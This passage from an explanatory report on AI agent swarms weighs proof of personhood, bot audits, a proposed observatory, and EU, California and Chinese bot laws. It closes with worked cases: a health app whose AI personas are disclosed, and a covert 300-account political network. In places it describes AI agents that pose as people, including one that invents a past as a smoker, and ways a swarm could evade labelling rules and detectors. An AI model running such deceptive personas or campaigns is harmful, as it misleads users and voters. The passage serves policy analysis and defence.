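Proof of personhood would make a limit easier to enforce. An issuer, such as a public office, checks once that someone is a real and distinct person and gives them a digital credential. The person's phone can then prove to a platform that the credential is valid and has not been used there before. The platform learns that each account belongs to a different person, but not who that person is.

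However, millions of people online have no identity documents and would be excluded if platforms made the credential compulsory. Issuers could scan faces or irises instead, but a leaked scan is worse than a leaked password because nobody can change their iris. Dissidents have the most to lose from identity checks. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research on Egypt, where opponents of the regime used accounts without personal information and deleted posts that called for protest. Schroeder and colleagues would let people verify themselves and still post under a pseudonym, with strong legal protection against unmasking, but this protection would do little for people who fear the government that grants it.

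A credential also proves only that an account belongs to a person, not that the person writes the posts. Someone could rent out their credential or let an agent use it, and periodic checks would not catch a willing accomplice. Making the credential optional seems the best compromise, because readers could give more weight to verified accounts and everyone else could still post. However, the views of people without identity documents would still carry less weight in any debate where most users had a credential.

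### Warnings, audits and advertising money

Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm, explain why, and let users hide them. If users' own devices scored the posts, the platform wouldn't learn what they had chosen to filter out. But one device receives only a small part of a campaign, and coordination is visible mainly across many accounts, so a useful shield would still need scores from the platform. Users' reports could help improve those scores, but a swarm could vouch for its own posts and report its opponents in large numbers. Errors would also be hard to notice, because people may never find out that their posts have disappeared from strangers' feeds.

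Audited figures on bot traffic would help address a conflict of interest: fake accounts raise the engagement numbers on which platforms earn money, and advertisers can't easily check how many of the views they buy are real. The main objection is that an audit can only count the bots that somebody detects. A figure of 2% could mean that a platform has few bots or that its detector misses most of them, and a company that improved its detector would look worse. To address this, auditors could add invented campaigns to a private copy of the platform's data, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, and measure what share of them the detector finds. They could then publish that share alongside the bot count.

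Cutting off advertising revenue would hurt operators who run swarms for profit. Under this proposal, platforms would pay nothing for content that a malicious swarm spreads, and would discount fake engagement when they rank posts and share revenue. Losing this revenue might end the fake news business in Bangladesh, but it would not stop a state that wants to influence an election, because the state doesn't expect to earn money from its campaign. Discounting fake engagement in rankings is therefore more useful, since it also reduces the reach of political swarms. Under either measure, genuine publishers would lose income or readers whenever the detector was wrong, so they would need a quick way to appeal.

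Schroeder and colleagues also want action against the private companies that sell fake engagement and whole influence campaigns, and say the rules must cover political parties and officeholders. Extending the rules to politicians may be the hardest part to pass, because some of those who would have to vote for it are customers of these companies.

### An international observatory

Since each company sees only part of a campaign, Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, charities and international bodies. Its members would agree on standards of evidence, share what they know and publish verified reports of incidents. An impartial body could investigate serious cross-border cases. The observatory would impose no penalties, but national regulators could act on its reports. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues suggest regional early-warning networks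 in Africa, built on bodies such as the African Union that already coordinate election observers.

As with defensive agents, the danger is that governments would use an observatory against genuine protest. Ethiopia's government has already used the language of fact-checking in its own messages, and Uganda blocked social media during its 2021 election in response to the removal of accounts linked to the government. An observatory made up of states would face this kind of pressure, but one without states might struggle to get data or attention.

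Publishing the evidence and error rates with every finding would help, because outsiders could then challenge the observatory's reports. A rule that the observatory describes networks but never recommends removing particular people's posts would also help. With those limits it would be slow, perhaps too slow to help in the last week of an election campaign, but it could give the public a more complete picture than the separate reports companies now choose to release.

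### European Union law in December 2026

The EU has two main laws that bear on groups of agents, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban covers only techniques that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so it is narrower than most of the philosophical definitions of manipulation. But a company can break it without meaning to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

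Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide conversational AI systems must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret this duty, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Under the guidelines, the duty covers social media bots, and a line in the terms of service or a vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough to meet it. They also state that an agent must disclose the person on whose behalf it acts, even when it is one of several agents working together.

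Anyone who uses AI to publish text that informs the public about politics, health or other matters of public interest must also label the text, unless a person has properly reviewed it, including its facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People acting for purely personal reasons don't have to label what they publish. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

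Systems that researchers develop and use solely for science are exempt from Article 50. The European Commission gives the example of an experiment on whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one. A repeat of the Zurich experiment on Reddit might therefore be exempt, although research ethics and data protection rules would still apply.

The Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are talking to AI. The only delay in Article 50 was for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, which systems already on the market in August had to add by 2 December 2026.

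The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, sets its strictest rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must regularly assess whether their services put elections and public debate at risk, including through fake or automated accounts, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Independent auditors check their work, and approved researchers can request data. A platform that suspends an account must give its reasons and allow an appeal, which gives users some protection against faulty detectors. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its blue "verified" badge without a real identity check.

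### California and China

California's bot disclosure law passed in 2018 and took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to deceive people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot does not violate the law. The law defines a bot as an account whose actions are all or nearly all automated. It covers only large websites and imposes no duty on the platforms themselves.

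China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid online services from using algorithms to register fake accounts or to fake likes, comments and reposts. Since September 2025, China has also required AI services to label the text, images and other content they generate, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for these labels and add their own to content they suspect is AI-generated, and users must declare AI content that they post.

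China has also gone furthest in tying accounts to people. Platforms must verify users' identities, even if the users post under other names. In July 2025 the government added a voluntary national digital ID, which lets people register with a platform without giving it their name. This resembles proof of personhood, except that the state can still connect the account to the person. Such a system makes it harder to run a large domestic network of fake accounts, and also harder to criticize the government anonymously.

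### Two cases

The first case is the redesigned stop-smoking app, whose notice states that Maya, Tom and Priya are a single AI program run by one clinic. The second is a covert network of 300 accounts that pose as voters and run on an open-weight model. In the table, each law is assumed to apply where the users live.

| Law | Disclosed health app | Covert political network |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Allowed, unless it manipulates users and significant harm is likely | Banned only if significant harm is likely |
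| AI Act, Article 50 | Complies, if it also reminds users | Breaks the law when its accounts converse or publish unlabelled political text |
| Digital Services Act | Doesn't apply to the clinic's own app | Very large platforms must reduce the risk |
| California's bot law | Complies, because the agents are disclosed | Illegal if the accounts are automated and aim to influence a vote |
| China's rules | Must label AI content | Banned, with real-name checks on accounts |

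Because the app gives health advice, the clinic would probably have to repeat its notice from time to time. Each agent would also have to name the clinic, so an attentive user could work out that all three share an operator. But the guidelines don't require the part of the notice saying that the agents' agreement is scripted and counts as one opinion.

The original app, in which Maya invents a past as a smoker, shows a gap in these laws. It could comply with Article 50 by displaying an AI label and the clinic's name. Article 5 would probably not apply, because encouraging someone to quit smoking is unlikely to cause significant harm. European consumer law bars businesses from misleading customers about a service's main features. That rule might cover an invented recovery story if the clinic charges for the app. California's bot law would apply only if the agents were selling something, such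 as nicotine patches, and even then the AI label would protect the clinic.

The covert network plainly breaks Article 50 when its accounts chat with voters, wherever the operator is based. It could try to avoid the duty to label published political text by having a person review each post, but that exception also requires somebody to take editorial responsibility, and the Commission expects their identity to be public, which would end the secrecy. Likes and very short comments that don't really convey knowledge, opinions or facts don't need that label, so 300 accounts could still make a post look popular by liking it. An operator abroad can also ignore a European fine, and the developer of an open-weight model generally has no duty under Article 50 when it supplies only the model.

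California's law fits the network better if the network is fully automated and tries to win votes. The law doesn't cover a campaign that spreads distrust of the courts without trying to affect an election or a sale. It also may not cover accounts for which people do a substantial part of the work, as they did in most of the campaigns that AI companies have exposed. In China, the network would have trouble opening 300 accounts aimed at domestic readers. But the rules for Chinese platforms didn't stop the large operation that OpenAI described, which targeted dissidents and foreign officials.

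The Digital Services Act has the best chance of affecting the network, because it regulates companies that European authorities can identify and fine. It requires them to reduce the overall risk rather than catch every operation, so a platform could comply and still miss 300 accounts that each promote the campaign's claim only once a day. Approved researchers might find those accounts by comparing data from several platforms, if the platforms hand over enough of it before the vote.
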